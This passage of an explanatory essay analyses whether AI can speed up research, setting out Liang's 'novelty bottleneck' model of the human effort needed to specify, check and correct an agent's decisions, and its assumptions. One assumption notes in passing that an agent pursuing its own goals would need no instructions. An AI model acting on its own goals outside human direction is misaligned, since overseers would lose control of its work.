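If algorithms supply half of overall progress, a hundredfold increase in labour would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast under the square-root rule, but only 2.5 times as fast with fixed waiting. Whether progress can keep accelerating by itself, without more chips, depends largely on which is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers thinking a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster implies that only about 2% of research time is such waiting. Nobody has published a measurement of that share, and the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted might have helped to estimate it.

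### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies similar reasoning to human judgement. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, which means that the AI agent can't predict what the person directing it would want. The person has to specify those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and break the work into suitable pieces. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, total human effort is

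H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Twice the task therefore takes twice the human effort. Better agents make the bracket smaller, but effort still grows in step with the task. In one of Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable agent reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and a task ten times as long still took about ten times the effort.

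The novel decisions limit the speedup, as the serial share does in Amdahl's law. Extra agents can divide up the routine work, but on a novel task they wait for the same person to think. A larger human team can help somewhat. In Liang's model, the best-sized team finishes a project 100 times as large in 10 times as long, though total human effort still rises a hundredfold. He uses this to explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than five to ten months. The insights that connect the routine phases still have to come one after another.

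Faster thinking would therefore help with decisions that must be made in sequence, while more copies would help very little. If a project contains 300 novel decisions in a row, a mind that makes each one ten times as fast finishes them in a tenth of the time, while ten minds at the old speed are hardly any faster than one. Nobody can make a human think ten times as fast, so this gain is available only once a machine can make the novel decisions itself. Machines did badly at this in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

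Liang states five assumptions and considers what happens if each fails:

- **Decisions are independent.** If one high-level instruction settles many smaller decisions, people have less to specify, possibly far less.
- **Each decision is either novel or routine.** In practice an agent may get a partly familiar decision right 70% of the time. That softens the result without removing it, since people still have to step in for some share of decisions.
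- **People have to inspect the output.** Where a program can do the checking, as with code that has tests, the cost of checking can almost disappear.
- **People know what they want before they start.** In exploratory work they often find out along the way, which keeps them more involved. An agent that pursued its own goals would need no instructions at all, but Liang leaves that case outside the model.
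- **The agent doesn't learn during a task.** If it did, decisions that were novel at the beginning could become routine by the end.

The last is the weakest, and Liang thinks it is the most likely to overturn his result. Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions. If 30% are novel however much the agent learns, a person has to specify 300 of them. If the agent learns so well that the chance of the nth decision being novel falls to 1/n, the person has to specify only about 7.5 on average. The person would still have to check the decisions, though. At 0.05 units of time each, that would take 50 units, so a program would have to do most of the checking too before the person was nearly free.

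Today's agents do not change their weights during a task, so the assumption holds fairly well for an afternoon's work. It is much less reasonable for a research programme that lasts years, because a company trains several new models in that time and each can learn from its predecessors' work. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example. The models of March could do almost none of it, but by November their successors could do most of it. Those successors had the advantage of a test that a computer could score. A choice between two research directions may take months to score, and a direction that nobody takes is never scored.
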